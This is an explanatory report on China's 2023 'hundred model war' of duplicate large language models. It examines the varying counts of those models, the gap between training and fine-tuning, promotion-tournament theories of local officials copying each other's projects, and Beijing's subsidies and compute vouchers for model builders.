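# China's "hundred model war" of 2023 and local-government subsidies for duplicate AI models

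## What the "hundred model war" was

The "hundred model war" (百模大战) is the Chinese name for the rush to release large language models that began in 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT. By that autumn, Chinese companies, universities and research institutes had released more than a hundred models, many of them similar. City governments used subsidies to compete for developers, including compute vouchers, which pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing power. State media mostly presented the large number of competing models as a sign of vigour, but in 2024 Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu and had launched one of the first of the new chatbots, called it a waste of computing power.

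Most of the builders were investor-backed private firms, which makes it harder to blame the duplication on officials. A founder copies a rival for different reasons than a mayor copies a neighbouring city's subsidy, but both decisions may have contributed to the same model.

### Large language models and what it takes to build one

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The training program feeds the model a passage, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions, the model can translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code. Chen (2025), writing on competition law, says large AI models have from billions to trillions of parameters, and distinguishes general models from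 those for a single industry or a narrower field.

Older language systems relied on data that people labelled by hand at great expense, and a system built for one task was no use for another, as Gao explained in *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023), a newspaper feature from Shanghai. The newer method grew out of a Google paper on "self-attention", which lets a network identify the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence. Developers could then use the mass of unlabelled text on the internet and adapt one big model to many purposes with a small adjustment.

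Much of the later argument about waste depends on the difference between training a foundation model and fine-tuning one. A foundation model is a general model that a developer trains from scratch, at high cost, and that others can adapt. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular use. *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (Lin, 2023) reports that in June 2023 the co-founder of an AI computing company said that training a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 for a month on a cluster of a thousand chips cost more than $12 million.

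*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) gives hardware figures for 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. At the high end, Tsinghua University and its partners trained GLM-130B, a foundation model, on 96 Nvidia A100 chips for two months, or roughly 138,000 chip-hours. At the low end, a Beijing university and the delivery company Meituan fine-tuned BERT, an existing Google model, on a single older chip in a few minutes for a project called ConSERT. The difference is partly due to size, because the ConSERT model was hundreds of times smaller. Fine-tuning a model the size of GLM-130B takes more chips and more time, but still only a small fraction of the computing used in the original training.

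Building a foundation model also takes different skills from fine-tuning one. The builder has to collect and clean an enormous body of text, then keep hundreds or thousands of chips working together for weeks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, prepared 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text for its model. Even strong companies ran short of computing power. Ding and Xiao note that Huawei stopped training its largest PanGu model early and that Alibaba cut a planned run of 120 days to 35. A firm that fine-tunes needs good examples from its own trade and a much smaller engineering team, but it can also announce that it has a large model.

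### From ChatGPT to the first Chinese chatbots

Chinese laboratories were building large models well before the "war". Li and Baptista, in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, reported a count by research institutes under the Ministry of Science and Technology: 2 models in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023. Three quarters of the 79 therefore predated the 2023 rush. Few people outside the laboratories had used them. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao found only four that were open to the public, and for some of these, users had to apply and describe their intended use.

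OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had 100 million active users. OpenAI did not offer its models in China. Ding and Xiao describe the anxiety this caused among Chinese commentators, who feared the country would miss a technological revolution. It also meant that Chinese companies had a very large home market where they did not have to compete with the leading product.

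The launches then came quickly. Gao lists Baidu's Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, the start of business testing for Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen on 7 April, a family of models from the facial-recognition company SenseTime on 10 April, and the Spark model from the speech-recognition company iFlytek on 6 May. On the first day of the university entrance exams in June, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a model with roughly a hundred billion parameters and reported that it beat ChatGPT on several Chinese exams. Firms further from the field also joined in. A Council on Foreign Relations tracker of the early announcements lists a chatbot for retail and finance from the online retailer JD and a promised demonstration from Qihoo 360, a security company that also runs a search engine.

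By September 2023 China's AI developers fell into several groups, which The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* described after long discussions with the main companies. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei wanted models to sell with their cloud computing services, while the social media companies Tencent and ByteDance wanted them for their own applications. Older AI firms such as SenseTime and iFlytek had existing products to defend, unlike start-ups such as the one that former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee was assembling. The other groups were universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, and state-backed laboratories in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen.

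These groups pooled little of their work. Zhang (2023) noted in *Beijing, Guangdong Lead China's R&D of Large Language Models, Report Shows* that only a few of the 79 models came from universities and businesses working together, and the ministry's researchers called such joint projects insufficient. Much of what critics later called waste was separate teams solving the same problems in parallel, which was visible by May 2023.

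Accounts differ on how regulation affected the hundred model war. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy state requirements for a late start, with the first eight approved models reaching the public only in August 2023. In *Hundred Model War*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, Colville instead points to loose oversight, which let a great many companies in. Both accounts can be right, because a company needed approval to open a chatbot to the general public but could train a model, demonstrate it and sell it to business customers with much less interference. In July, the regulator had also softened its draft rules after hearing from the industry. The rules delayed the release of public chatbots but did little to discourage companies from starting work on them.

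The research firm CCID Consulting counted 64 new Chinese models between January and July 2023, nearly as many as in the previous four years combined, according to Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023).

### The origin of the phrase

Entrepreneurs used the phrase before officials did. One of the earliest printed uses Colville found is from March 2023, when an unnamed AI entrepreneur told the podcast OneMoreAI that China needed a big model of its own and that the contest would end with a few strong ones. The expectation from the start was that most contenders would fail and the survivors would control the market.

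State media took up the phrase during the year. The Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily* used it for the whole field of competing model companies, and it appeared in a list of the ten buzzwords of 2023 on China Central Television. In September a senior Tencent executive spoke of a "war of a hundred models", according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Official use shifted the emphasis from the failure of most models to the benefits of having many. In October the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, treated the large number as good in itself, arguing that hundreds of models would build up the country's AI infrastructure and spread the technology through its industries. When companies began slashing prices in 2024, *People's Daily Online* changed the phrase to "hundred model price war" and still saw evidence of innovation in it.

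For Chinese speakers, the name recalls earlier events. Colville mentions the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战) of 1940, a much-mythologised campaign against the Japanese army under the communist commander Peng Dehuai. Its Chinese name differs from that of the "hundred model war" by one character. Gao instead compares the name to the "war of a thousand groups" (千团大战), a fight around 2010, in the early mobile internet, among websites that sold discounts to customers who bought together. Most of the sites disappeared. The character 团 means both "regiment" and "group", so the name of the group-buying war was itself a pun on that of the military campaign. It is hard to know which of the two the first users of "hundred model war" had in mind, though the group-buying war fits the entrepreneur's forecast better.

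### How many models there were

"Hundred" is a round number, and counts of the models range from about 70 to more than 1,500. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published the highest count at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (Yicai Global, 2025). China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) compares that figure with a world total of 3,755.

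More recent figures come from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and count filed and registered services instead. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a filing (备案). An application that uses a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. The regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives running totals for both. Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026) gives figures for Beijing and Shanghai. The table also includes an early estimate by a Beijing city official, reported in Jiang's *Beijing now home to half of China-developed AI models*.

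| Date | Count | Source | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 79 | Science ministry institutes, in Li and Baptista | Models released since 2020 with over one billion parameters |
| Mid-2023 | About 80 | Beijing official, in Jiang | Large language models launched, 40 of them in Beijing |
| July 2023 | Some 130 | CCID Consulting, in Caixin | Large language models launched since 2019 |
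| September 2023 | At least 130 | The brokerage CLSA, in BusinessWorld | Large language models, with dozens of industry models counted separately |
| July 2024 | Over 300 | Colville | Large language models, about 100 of them substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT |
| July 2025 | 1,509 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in China Daily | "Large models" released to date |
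| End of June 2026 | 169 | Xinhua | Filings in Shanghai |
| 23 July 2026 | 259 | Xinhua | Filings in Beijing: general, industry and on-device models |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Services filed nationwide, with another 955 applications registered |

The counts in the column vary too much between sources to be read as a growth curve. Reuters' *Baidu CEO says more than 70 large AI language models released* covered a September 2023 speech in which Robin Li spoke of "more than 70" models with over a billion parameters. The ministry's researchers had already found more than that in May using the same threshold, and CLSA counted at least 130 in September. The number of models almost certainly didn't fall and then nearly double within weeks.

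The totals are hard to interpret partly because the Chinese term 大模型 means "large model", not "large language model". English-language reports on the 79 usually called them all large language models, but Zhang's account of the same study also mentions models for images, speech, weather forecasting and drug research. Later totals may be even broader. Beijing's filings include industry models and small ones that run on a phone, and the total of 1,509 was published without any indication of how many were fine-tuned versions of other models. It is also unclear what counts as one model. Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0, which the press celebrated in 2021 as one gigantic model, was really a series of separate models under one name, so it could be counted as one model or four.

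Each filing is for a service, and one foundation model can support several services. A model that a company uses only internally may never appear in the list. The totals are cumulative, so they don't reliably show how many models are still in use. According to Colville, government statisticians judged only about 100 of the 300 models of 2024 to be substantial, but the dictionary entry does not explain the standard behind that judgement.

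The number of models attributed to Beijing also varies by source. Zhang gives the city 28 of the 79, while *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023), a *China Daily* article on Asia News Network, gives it 38. The second figure is probably right, since the Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* puts the city's share at nearly half.

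CLSA put China's share of the world's large language models at 40 percent in 2023, and the academy's figures for 2025 also work out at 40 percent. If the two are roughly comparable, the number of models grew about as fast outside China as inside it, and long lists of models are not peculiar to China. One office counts the filings by one rule, so they can be compared over time. They stood at 988 at the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and rose by 257 in the following four months. That is about 64 a month, as many as CCID counted in the first seven months of 2023 combined. Companies still bring out new services faster than they did at the height of the "war", even if the slogan may have passed.

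### What makes a model a duplicate

The total of 1,509 is a poor measure of duplication, so this report defines a duplicate model as a general foundation model that an organisation builds from scratch although comparable models are already available to the same users for the same purposes. Training from scratch accounts for most of the expense, so a cheap adaptation of someone else's model wastes little even if it turns out to be useless. A costly model is not a duplicate if it does something new or serves people whom existing models do not.

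Baichuan Intelligence is an example of this duplication. Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, started the company in the spring of 2023 to build an open model, one that others may download and adapt, as a rival to Llama 2 from the American company Meta. By September, Chinese developers could download open general models from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy and Alibaba, and Baichuan's public chatbot appeared within days of Baidu's. Baichuan's funding was private. One of its backers, Yuan Hongwei of the venture capital firm Z&Y Capital, told Reuters that she expected only two or three general models to dominate the market, and that she had chosen Baichuan for its founder. Such a bet can make sense for the investor even when the country as a whole pays for the same training run many times.

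In September 2023, Alibaba's shopping site Taobao was testing a feature for more precise product recommendations. The feature ran on Alibaba's existing model, Tongyi Qianwen, so Taobao does not count as having built a new foundation model. The phone maker OPPO and Zhejiang University were also building on Tongyi Qianwen, in some cases to train their own models. A loose count could include such adaptations as several more "Chinese large models", even though nobody had paid for a new foundation model.

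Many cases fall in between. In the summer of 2023, for example, the software company Transwarp announced a model for financial analysts, which could discuss shares, bonds and funds. Whether it was a duplicate depends on how Transwarp built it and whether a general model with some fine-tuning would have served analysts as well. People in the industry had less doubt about the general chatbots. According to Lin, one model entrepreneur told a forum in Shanghai that the dozen or so language models of the preceding months were all very similar. Investors told Reuters much the same in September.

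Duplicate models, such as similar chatbots from ten start-ups, are also distinct from duplicate construction (重复建设). This older term in Chinese economic policy refers to many localities investing more in the same industry or facility than their combined demand justifies. An example would be officials in ten cities each deciding to build a computing centre, with all ten left half-empty.

### The levels of government and who appoints local officials

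China has five levels of government: the centre; 31 provincial-level regions on the mainland; more than 300 prefectures and prefecture-level cities; some 2,800 counties, county-level cities and urban districts; and the townships. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of provinces, so their figures are often listed beside those of Guangdong, a province of more than 120 million people. Hangzhou and Shenzhen are one level below. Some places with the rank of counties are also called cities, which can mislead foreign readers. Lichuan, a mountain town in Hubei province whose AI computing centre Xinhua praises, is one of these, and answers to a prefecture under the province.

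At every level, the Communist Party's secretary outranks the governor or mayor. Local assemblies formally elect governors and mayors, but the Party picks the candidates. The central leadership chooses the heads of provinces, provincial Party committees choose those of cities, and city committees choose those of counties and districts. This practice of managing posts one level down dates from 1984, though the centre also controls the top posts in some of the largest cities. Residents have almost no say in whether a mayor is promoted. A small group of superiors decides, and they judge the mayors of neighbouring cities at the same time.

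Low-level governments also competed for model companies. At a press conference before the July 2023 World AI Conference, Yu Linwei, deputy head of Xuhui, one of Shanghai's sixteen districts, said that many companies making specialised models for games, medicine, finance and retail had gathered in the district. Yu promised them the district's full support in developing their own technology.

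## Why officials competing for promotion may copy each other's projects

A district official who courts AI companies, as Yu Linwei did in Xuhui, may want their taxes, the approval of superiors or a promotion. The best-known economic theory of Chinese local government treats promotion as the most important of these motives. Zhou Li-An, an economist at Peking University, set it out in *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究* (2007). He describes a promotion tournament (晋升锦标赛) in which officials of equal rank compete for higher posts, and their superiors pick the winner by comparing measured results, usually economic growth. Zhou meant the theory to explain both China's fast growth and the waste that came with it.

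### The contest and its five conditions

Zhou took the idea from the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, who in 1981 analysed contests in which a worker's reward depends on rank rather than absolute results. Ranking removes the effect of luck that everyone shares. If a recession takes two points off growth in every city, the order of the cities stays the same and a superior can still see who did best. A promise of promotion is also easier to believe than a promise of money, because someone has to fill a vacant post and superiors save nothing by cheating the winner. In the 1980s the central government let provinces keep part of any extra tax revenue, then often changed the terms when its own budget ran short.

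Zhou argues that such a contest needs at least five things:

1. Superiors control appointments and can set the standard for promotion.
2. Both sides can measure the criterion objectively, as with GDP growth, tax revenue or export earnings.
3. Superiors can separate each contestant's results from everyone else's and compare them.
4. Contestants have a good deal of control over their results.
5. Contestants cannot easily collude, for instance by all agreeing to take it easy.

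In his view China meets all five. The Party appoints from above. Provinces, cities and counties are easy to compare because they do much the same work, and each had a fairly complete economy even under central planning, whereas Soviet planners organised production by industry, which made regions hard to compare. Local leaders control land, permits, loan guarantees and policy favours. Officials are unlikely to collude because they have so much to lose. Only the winners of one round enter the next, and age limits mean that an official who misses a promotion may never get another chance. Of the 344 provincial Party secretaries and governors who served between 1979 and 2002, about 26 percent rose to a higher post and 42 percent left front-line posts.

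A promotion tournament can use criteria other than GDP. Zhou counts the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s as an earlier tournament, in which provinces outdid each other with wildly exaggerated claims about grain harvests. For the reform period, Qiao Kunyuan (2013) compared possible criteria in *我国官员晋升锦标赛机制* and found that only economic growth met the requirements. But the theory would also apply if superiors began to rank cities by computing power or the number of AI companies.

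### How targets grow on the way down

The national five-year plan that began in 2006 projected growth of 7.5 percent a year. In their own plans, the 31 provinces promised between 8.5 and 13 percent, with an average of 10.1 percent. The NDRC, the central planning agency, sent an urgent notice asking them all to slow down.

Zhou attributes the gap to the contest repeating at each level of government. A governor who needs fast growth to beat other governors makes the province's mayors compete over it too. The mayors do the same to their county heads, who do the same to the townships. No official wants to promise less than a rival, so each level raises the target it receives from above. A 2013 article in a Chinese finance journal, *我国官员晋升锦标赛机制的再考察*, examined provincial and city data from 1978 to 2010 and also found that competition was fiercer at the city level than at the provincial level.

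In a later review, *Promotion Tournaments* (2022), Zhou reports that from 1986 to 2015 provinces on average aimed higher than the centre, cities higher than provinces, and counties higher than cities. This pattern weakened after 2013, when the central leadership began telling officials to pay less attention to GDP. The same process could multiply AI projects. If a province plans for a certain amount of computing power and leaves its cities to compete over it, each city has a reason to offer more than its share.

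### Why a rival's project is worth copying

Two mayors who want the same post cannot both get it, unlike two companies, which can both profit from a deal. Zhou argued in 2004, and again in the later papers, that when one official's promotion lowers another's chances, each gains by improving his own results and also by holding back his rival's. Zhou used this to explain local protectionism and duplicate construction, two long-standing complaints about the Chinese economy. In local protectionism, officials keep out goods from elsewhere or steer business to local firms. In duplicate construction, they encourage companies to enter an industry that a competing region already has, even when losses look likely.

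A joint project does little to help either official win promotion. If two cities share a computing centre and both grow faster by the same amount, their order in the ranking does not change. Building a second centre may waste money, but it stops the other city from pulling ahead.

Zhou's review cites a 2007 model by the economist Liu Ruiming that may explain why a second city builds the same thing instead of something better. In the model, officials who dislike risk and have limited information find it rational to imitate their competitors. A mayor who copies a rival's project can expect roughly the same result, whereas an original project might do better or might fail while the rival's succeeds.

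Copying is not inevitable, however. Xu, Li and Wang (2007), in *区域一体化、经济增长与政治晋升*, started from the same assumption about promotion and showed that under some conditions officials will open their markets to neighbours instead of closing them. They developed their model because some Chinese provinces were integrating their economies while others were putting up barriers.

### Two mayors and an AI project

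In a simple example, two mayors compete for one promotion that each values at 10. Each can launch an AI project, which takes effort equivalent to 2 on the same scale. If only one mayor launches a project, that mayor wins the promotion with probability 0.8. If both or neither do, each has a probability of 0.5.

If neither mayor builds, each has a 50% chance of a prize worth 10, so each expects 5. If only one builds, that mayor expects 8 minus 2, or 6, and the other expects 2. If both build, each expects 5 minus 2, or 3.

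| One mayor's expected payoff | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 6 | 3 |
| Does not build | 5 | 2 |

Each mayor does better by building, whatever the rival does. A mayor who builds gets 6 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if neither had built. An agreement to hold back would not last, since either mayor could gain 1 by breaking it.

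Neither payoff includes the city's spending. Suppose each project is a computing centre that costs 500 million yuan, and one centre would serve both cities. Spending another 500 million yuan on a second centre would be a waste, but it wouldn't change any of the payoffs in the table.

The result depends on the numbers. Building raises a mayor's chance of promotion by 0.3 whatever the rival does. With promotion worth 10, that gain is worth 3, which is more than the effort of 2. If a lone builder won with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8, the gain would be worth only 1.5 and neither mayor would build. The dispute over the theory is largely about the size of this gain, because critics doubt that good results improve an official's chances by much.

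### Who pays for a failed project

The mayors in the example can ignore the cost because someone else will pay it. Economists call this a soft budget constraint, meaning that an unprofitable project can continue because a state backer is expected to cover its losses. Zhou finds this problem in both local governments and the companies they favour. Local governments overspend because nobody has seen the central government or a province let one of them go bankrupt, and the companies overspend because the local government backs them.

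State-owned firms have long been able to spend beyond their means, and Zhou argues that competition for promotion spreads this problem to private ones. His example is Tieben, a medium-sized private steelmaker in Changzhou, a city in Jiangsu province. The city government wanted to catch up with its neighbours and pushed the company to become a giant quickly, offering favours that included government credit guarantees. He concludes that once a local government uses a company to overtake its rivals, the company no longer has to live within its means, whoever owns it. This matters for the hundred model war because most model builders were private, and private ownership alone does not show that a firm faced market discipline.

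A penalty for waste would change the mayors' choice. In the example, if the penalty for losses on a failed project, perhaps a reprimand, were greater than 1, the total cost of building would exceed 3 and neither mayor would build. Short tenures weaken such penalties, because a mayor may have left the post before the losses appear.

Markets can also impose some discipline. In a 2018 article, *“官场＋市场”与中国增长故事*, Zhou argues that officials compete through local firms, which must also compete with firms from elsewhere. An official can help a company but cannot make customers in other provinces buy from it. Market competition therefore disciplines a private model company that sells nationwide much more than a computing centre that relies on its own city government for customers.

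Duplicate construction can also occur when the country as a whole invests too little. Yang Peihong (2006), in *重复建设的政治经济学分析*, distinguishes it from over-investment and uses the term only for government-led investment. By that reasoning, a national shortage of AI chips would not prove that every local computing centre was needed.

### Whether growth brought promotion

The main evidence for the theory comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), a study of China's top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. Leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

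Other researchers soon disagreed. In 2007, Opper and Brehm compared the effects of economic performance and personal networks, and found that connections significantly affected promotion while performance had no clear effect. In 2010, Tao Ran and colleagues re-examined provincial data and found that economic growth had no significant effect on promotion. Lian Hong (2013), who summarises both studies in *激励设计、上下级互动和政企关系*, thinks the dispute arose because researchers had paid too little attention to how appraisals work in practice.

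In the review, Zhou disputes how Tao and his colleagues define promotion and measure relative performance. They treated a governor's move to deputy minister as a sideways step. By the same rule, a deputy minister who became a deputy governor would have been demoted, which Zhou thinks unrealistic. When they compared a leader's growth record with the predecessor's, they too found a significant link with promotion, but it disappeared when they also adjusted for national growth in the two periods. Zhou replies that there is no reason to assume superiors use this more complicated measure, and that the question must be tested with data. That is fair, but a result that depends on the choice of measure is not very robust.

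Zhou is more persuasive in answering the objection that superiors do not promote by numbers alone. He accepts this, but says a contest can motivate people as long as they broadly agree on what counts, much as schoolchildren can compete for a prize that has no exact formula. He cites a 1998 survey of 121 officials at the Central Party School, of whom 52 percent named a person's record as the main factor in promotion, 22 percent opportunity and 18 percent connections. He also responds to the claim that officials falsify GDP figures, saying they would hardly take the risk if the figures did not matter. This may be enough to explain copying, because the mayors in the example act on the odds they believe in, even if they are wrong about how superiors choose.

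Other critics accept that the tournament existed but argue that it faded. Mei and Zhai (2018), in *Is Performance-Based Promotion Sustainable?*, studied 124 mayors of 16 large cities between 1982 and 2011. Of these, 38 were promoted, 49 moved sideways, and 37 retired or took honorary posts, which the study counted as demotion. Over the whole period, mayors whose cities grew faster did somewhat better, but the link was weak. It lost significance when each city's growth was measured against that of the others, which is a problem for a theory about relative performance. From 1992 to 2001, growth clearly helped a mayor's career by either measure. From 2002 to 2011, the relationship was slightly negative and statistically insignificant, and seniority predicted promotion instead.

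Mei and Zhai suggest that few officials knew how to produce fast growth in the early years, so those who did stood out. Once everyone had learned, in their account, growth rates converged and superiors could no longer tell much from them about who was able. With about forty mayors in each decade, their study could easily have missed a modest effect, so the last result is weaker evidence than it looks. By contrast, a 2018 study by Landry and colleagues, which Zhou also reviews, found that relative growth in GDP and revenue mattered more for promotion in cities and counties than in provinces.

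On paper, the appraisal system for local leaders punishes failure more reliably than it rewards success. For *地方领导干部激励机制的运作与绩效*, Zuo Cai (2017) collected some 600 documents, most from 2008 or later, that set out how provinces, cities and counties appraise the leaders below them. Where the documents gave a figure, meeting performance targets made up a little under half of a leader's annual appraisal on average, but the share ranged from nothing to 72 percent. Leaders who missed certain key targets could lose the right to promotion for a time. Those who met every target had no guarantee of a good appraisal, and in some places even an excellent appraisal gave them no priority.

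Lian saw something similar between 2008 and 2011, when he spent several months a year with the staff of a city government department and watched three annual appraisals. Superiors first helped every subordinate unit pass, adjusting the data if necessary. They then ranked the units but kept the gaps small, because they needed good relations with all of them. Lian calls this a weak ranking incentive. He observed only one department, though, and contests among mayors may be harsher.

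Zhou concedes that the results conflict depending on the level of government, the period and the definition of promotion, and that most studies show correlation, not cause. Together, the studies support a limited version of the theory. Alongside connections and seniority, economic growth probably helped some officials' careers, most clearly in the 1990s and at the lower levels of government.

### Evidence from rival cities

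Fang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*, used data on Chinese cities from 2003 to 2019 to test whether rivalry changes what officials do with public money, which studies of careers cannot show. They first estimated each mayor's chance of promotion from age, education, time in office, factional ties and the city's economic performance. They treated two mayors in the same province as close rivals if their chances were similar. They then counted how many procurement contracts each mayor's city government gave to firms from the other's city, and measured how much firms in one city invested in the other.

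Cities whose mayors were close rivals for promotion did less business with each other. When the gap between two mayors' chances of promotion widened by about ten percentage points, contracts between their cities rose by 3 percent and investment by 4 percent. Firms, especially those owned by local governments, seem to have acted on their mayors' unstated wishes.

Neighbouring cities might avoid each other for many reasons, so Fang and colleagues compared neighbours in the same province with neighbours across a provincial border. Cities on opposite sides of a border also affect each other's economies, but their mayors do not compete for the same posts. Among neighbours in the same province, the wider gap was associated with 3 percent more contracts and 10 percent more investment. The effect disappeared across provincial borders. This is the strongest evidence here that competition for promotion,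 and not simply distance or trade, affects how cities treat each other, although the effects are modest.

Fang and colleagues measured protectionism. The closest evidence for copying is a 2016 study by Yu, Zhou and Zhu, which Zhou's review describes. In that study, investment in one city moved more closely with investment in cities of similar economic size in the same province than with investment in cities that were merely nearby. One would expect this if mayors watch their rivals, though cities of similar size may also have similar needs.

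### How well the theory fits AI

None of these studies tests whether an official was promoted because of an AI project. The most recent data, from Fang and colleagues, end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. The appraisal rules Zuo studied end in 2015, too early to include a target for language models. The state press reports how many models have completed filing in Beijing and Shanghai, but these counts are not targets, and even a target would not show that promotions depended on meeting it. Applying the theory to AI therefore means asking how well the five conditions hold.

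Central control of appointments is the same for AI as for steel. Collusion is probably just as difficult, since a promise not to build would be as easy to break as in the example.

Officials can count models, companies or computing capacity, but none of these counts is a good measure of quality. Officials may not need a separate AI target, because a new computing centre already counts as investment. In Zuo's sample of provincial rules for city leaders, GDP, fixed investment and investment attraction together carried about 12 percent of the weight on average, while environmental protection alone carried 14 percent. An AI project could therefore improve a mayor's score under the existing criteria, but only slightly.

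Zhou warns that a contest between very unequal places fails because the strong can win without trying and the weak give up. Beijing had about half of China's large models in 2023, and few mayors could hope to match it. *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2020) described China's regional AI clusters as specialised, even as they competed for talent and capital. Specialised clusters are harder to rank and duplicate each other less. The theory better fits two middling cities in the same province that could each afford a computing centre but could not attract a leading laboratory.

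Officials also have more control over the results of building a computing centre than of developing a model. A mayor can provide land, arrange loans and have a building open within a few years, but a good model depends on scarce engineers and on research that may fail. If officials were seeking promotion, they would probably prefer computing centres, and projects that are easy to see. Wu and Zhou found in 2018 that city spending on visible works such as roads and parks peaked in a leader's third year in office, while spending on drains showed no such pattern. The same motive would favour opening an AI centre over making the models that run in it safe, because safety is harder to see.

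A simple contest over GDP growth is a less likely explanation for the hundred model war because in December 2013 the Party's Organisation Department told local authorities to stop ranking places by GDP growth and to stop judging officials mainly by it. By 2023, leaders had to balance growth against the environment, welfare, innovation and secure supply chains. Zhou describes this as a tournament with several goals. Such a tournament could reward an official for promoting AI as innovation even if the project added little to growth. But as Zhou warned in 2007, adding goals leaves more room for subjective judgement, which makes the contest less effective.

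### Other reasons to build

Tax revenue may explain many of the same decisions. The economist Yingyi Qian and others developed an older theory that Chinese local governments promote business because they keep part of the taxes. A city that attracts a successful AI company could collect taxes from it for years. Zhou objects that the money goes to the city, not the mayor, and that officials stayed just as keen on growth after a 1994 reform moved revenue to the central government. The two motives are hard to separate, though, because superiors judge officials partly on revenue growth.

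Officials may also want to show loyalty to central policy. Arenal and colleagues describe AI as an essential part of China's wider economic and geopolitical strategy, so a mayor who supports it shows agreement with the leadership whether or not a rival does the same. Zuo found that targets can work in this way without a firm link to promotion, because local leaders learn from them what their superiors care about. Where a province's rules gave more weight to economic goals than to social ones, the share of city budgets spent on education, health and social security grew more slowly the next year. In this account, cities copy each other because they all follow the same instructions from above. Lin and Liu's *地方保护和市场分割* (2004) similarly traces much of local protectionism to the state's old strategy of catching up in heavy industry, which local governments continued after the centre gave them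 more power. In 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, a choice that central policy had encouraged.

Fear of missing out may have been even stronger after ChatGPT. Even a mayor who did not expect AI to bring a promotion could worry about running the only large city without a project. Mei and Zhai think officials kept pursuing growth after it stopped helping their careers because it was safe, while a new policy in another field might fail and bring blame. Doing what every other city does offers similar protection from blame. People can also care about rank for its own sake. Zhou cites an experiment by Charness and Grieco in which people did better at creative tasks when the researchers ranked them, even though everyone received the same pay.

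These motives would produce different spending patterns. If officials were seeking promotion, cities should have copied rivals of similar standing in their own province and spent most on AI when their leaders were at a critical age or point in their term. If officials wanted tax revenue, the leader's age should not matter, and money should have gone to companies likely to earn taxable profits. If they wanted to show loyalty to the central government, projects should have surged after each central announcement, including in cities with no close rival. If they feared missing out, they should have copied the most famous projects, even in provinces whose officials they would never compete with for a post.

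## City subsidies for training models: Beijing, Shanghai and the spread of compute vouchers

In July 2023 Beijing's economy and information technology bureau offered more than 40 million yuan, about $5.6 million, to a first batch of companies training large language models (Cheng 2023, *Game-changer AI gets full support*, *China Daily*). Beijing was far ahead of other Chinese cities in AI, so competition with them is an unlikely motive. Officials talked instead about competing with the United States. At that month's AI conference in Shanghai, Yu Linwei of Xuhui district warned that if China did not have its own general model by the end of the year, it might fall too far behind to see the Americans' tail lights.

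### Whether Beijing's money drew the builders

The dates suggest that companies were building models before Beijing published its support measures in May 2023. Yang (2023) reported in *Large models benchmarking ChatGPT to be built* that the city promised in February to help leading companies build models to match ChatGPT. Baidu released its chatbot a month later. In May the city government published 21 measures for AI, which Beijing Municipal Government (2023) summarised in English. Officials planned to build new public computing centres, manage several clouds through one platform and have cloud companies offer more computing power to the public. According to the South China Morning Post, the city also signed up a first batch of 39 partners. The listed model builders included Baidu, Alibaba and the security company 360, all of which had already launched their models.

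Beijing already had 38 large models at the end of May, Gao reported, about six weeks before the bureau announced its 40 million yuan.

A founder could still have started in the spring hoping for the money, since the February promise was public. But the sum was small. Split equally among the 38 models, it would have given each about a million yuan. The whole sum would have paid for two weeks of one company's training at the price mentioned earlier, $12 million a month for a thousand chips.

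Beijing's share of the country's model developers did not grow much afterwards either. According to a city white paper from November 2023, reported by Finet (2023), Beijing had 122 teams working on large models, about half the national total. In May, it had nearly half of the country's models. This is weak evidence, because one figure counts teams and the other counts models, and other cities had introduced subsidies in the meantime, but there is no sign that developers rushed to Beijing for the money. The city also led in AI before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022 it had 1,048 core AI companies, 29 percent of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Industry Ranks First in Five Aspects Nationwide* (2023).

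By early June 2023, Shanghai and Shenzhen had also introduced measures to support AI (Jin 2023, *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*).

### How a compute voucher works

Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* analysed two of Beijing's 2023 policy documents and concluded that policymakers saw compute as a major challenge. In October that year, the city's economy and information technology bureau published a plan to offer compute vouchers until 2025. Trivium China's *Recouping with coupons* (2023) attributed the plan to the price of compute, which was too high for many promising companies. By then, more than a hundred companies with large models were working in Beijing, according to Huanqiu's *人工智能大模型* (2023).

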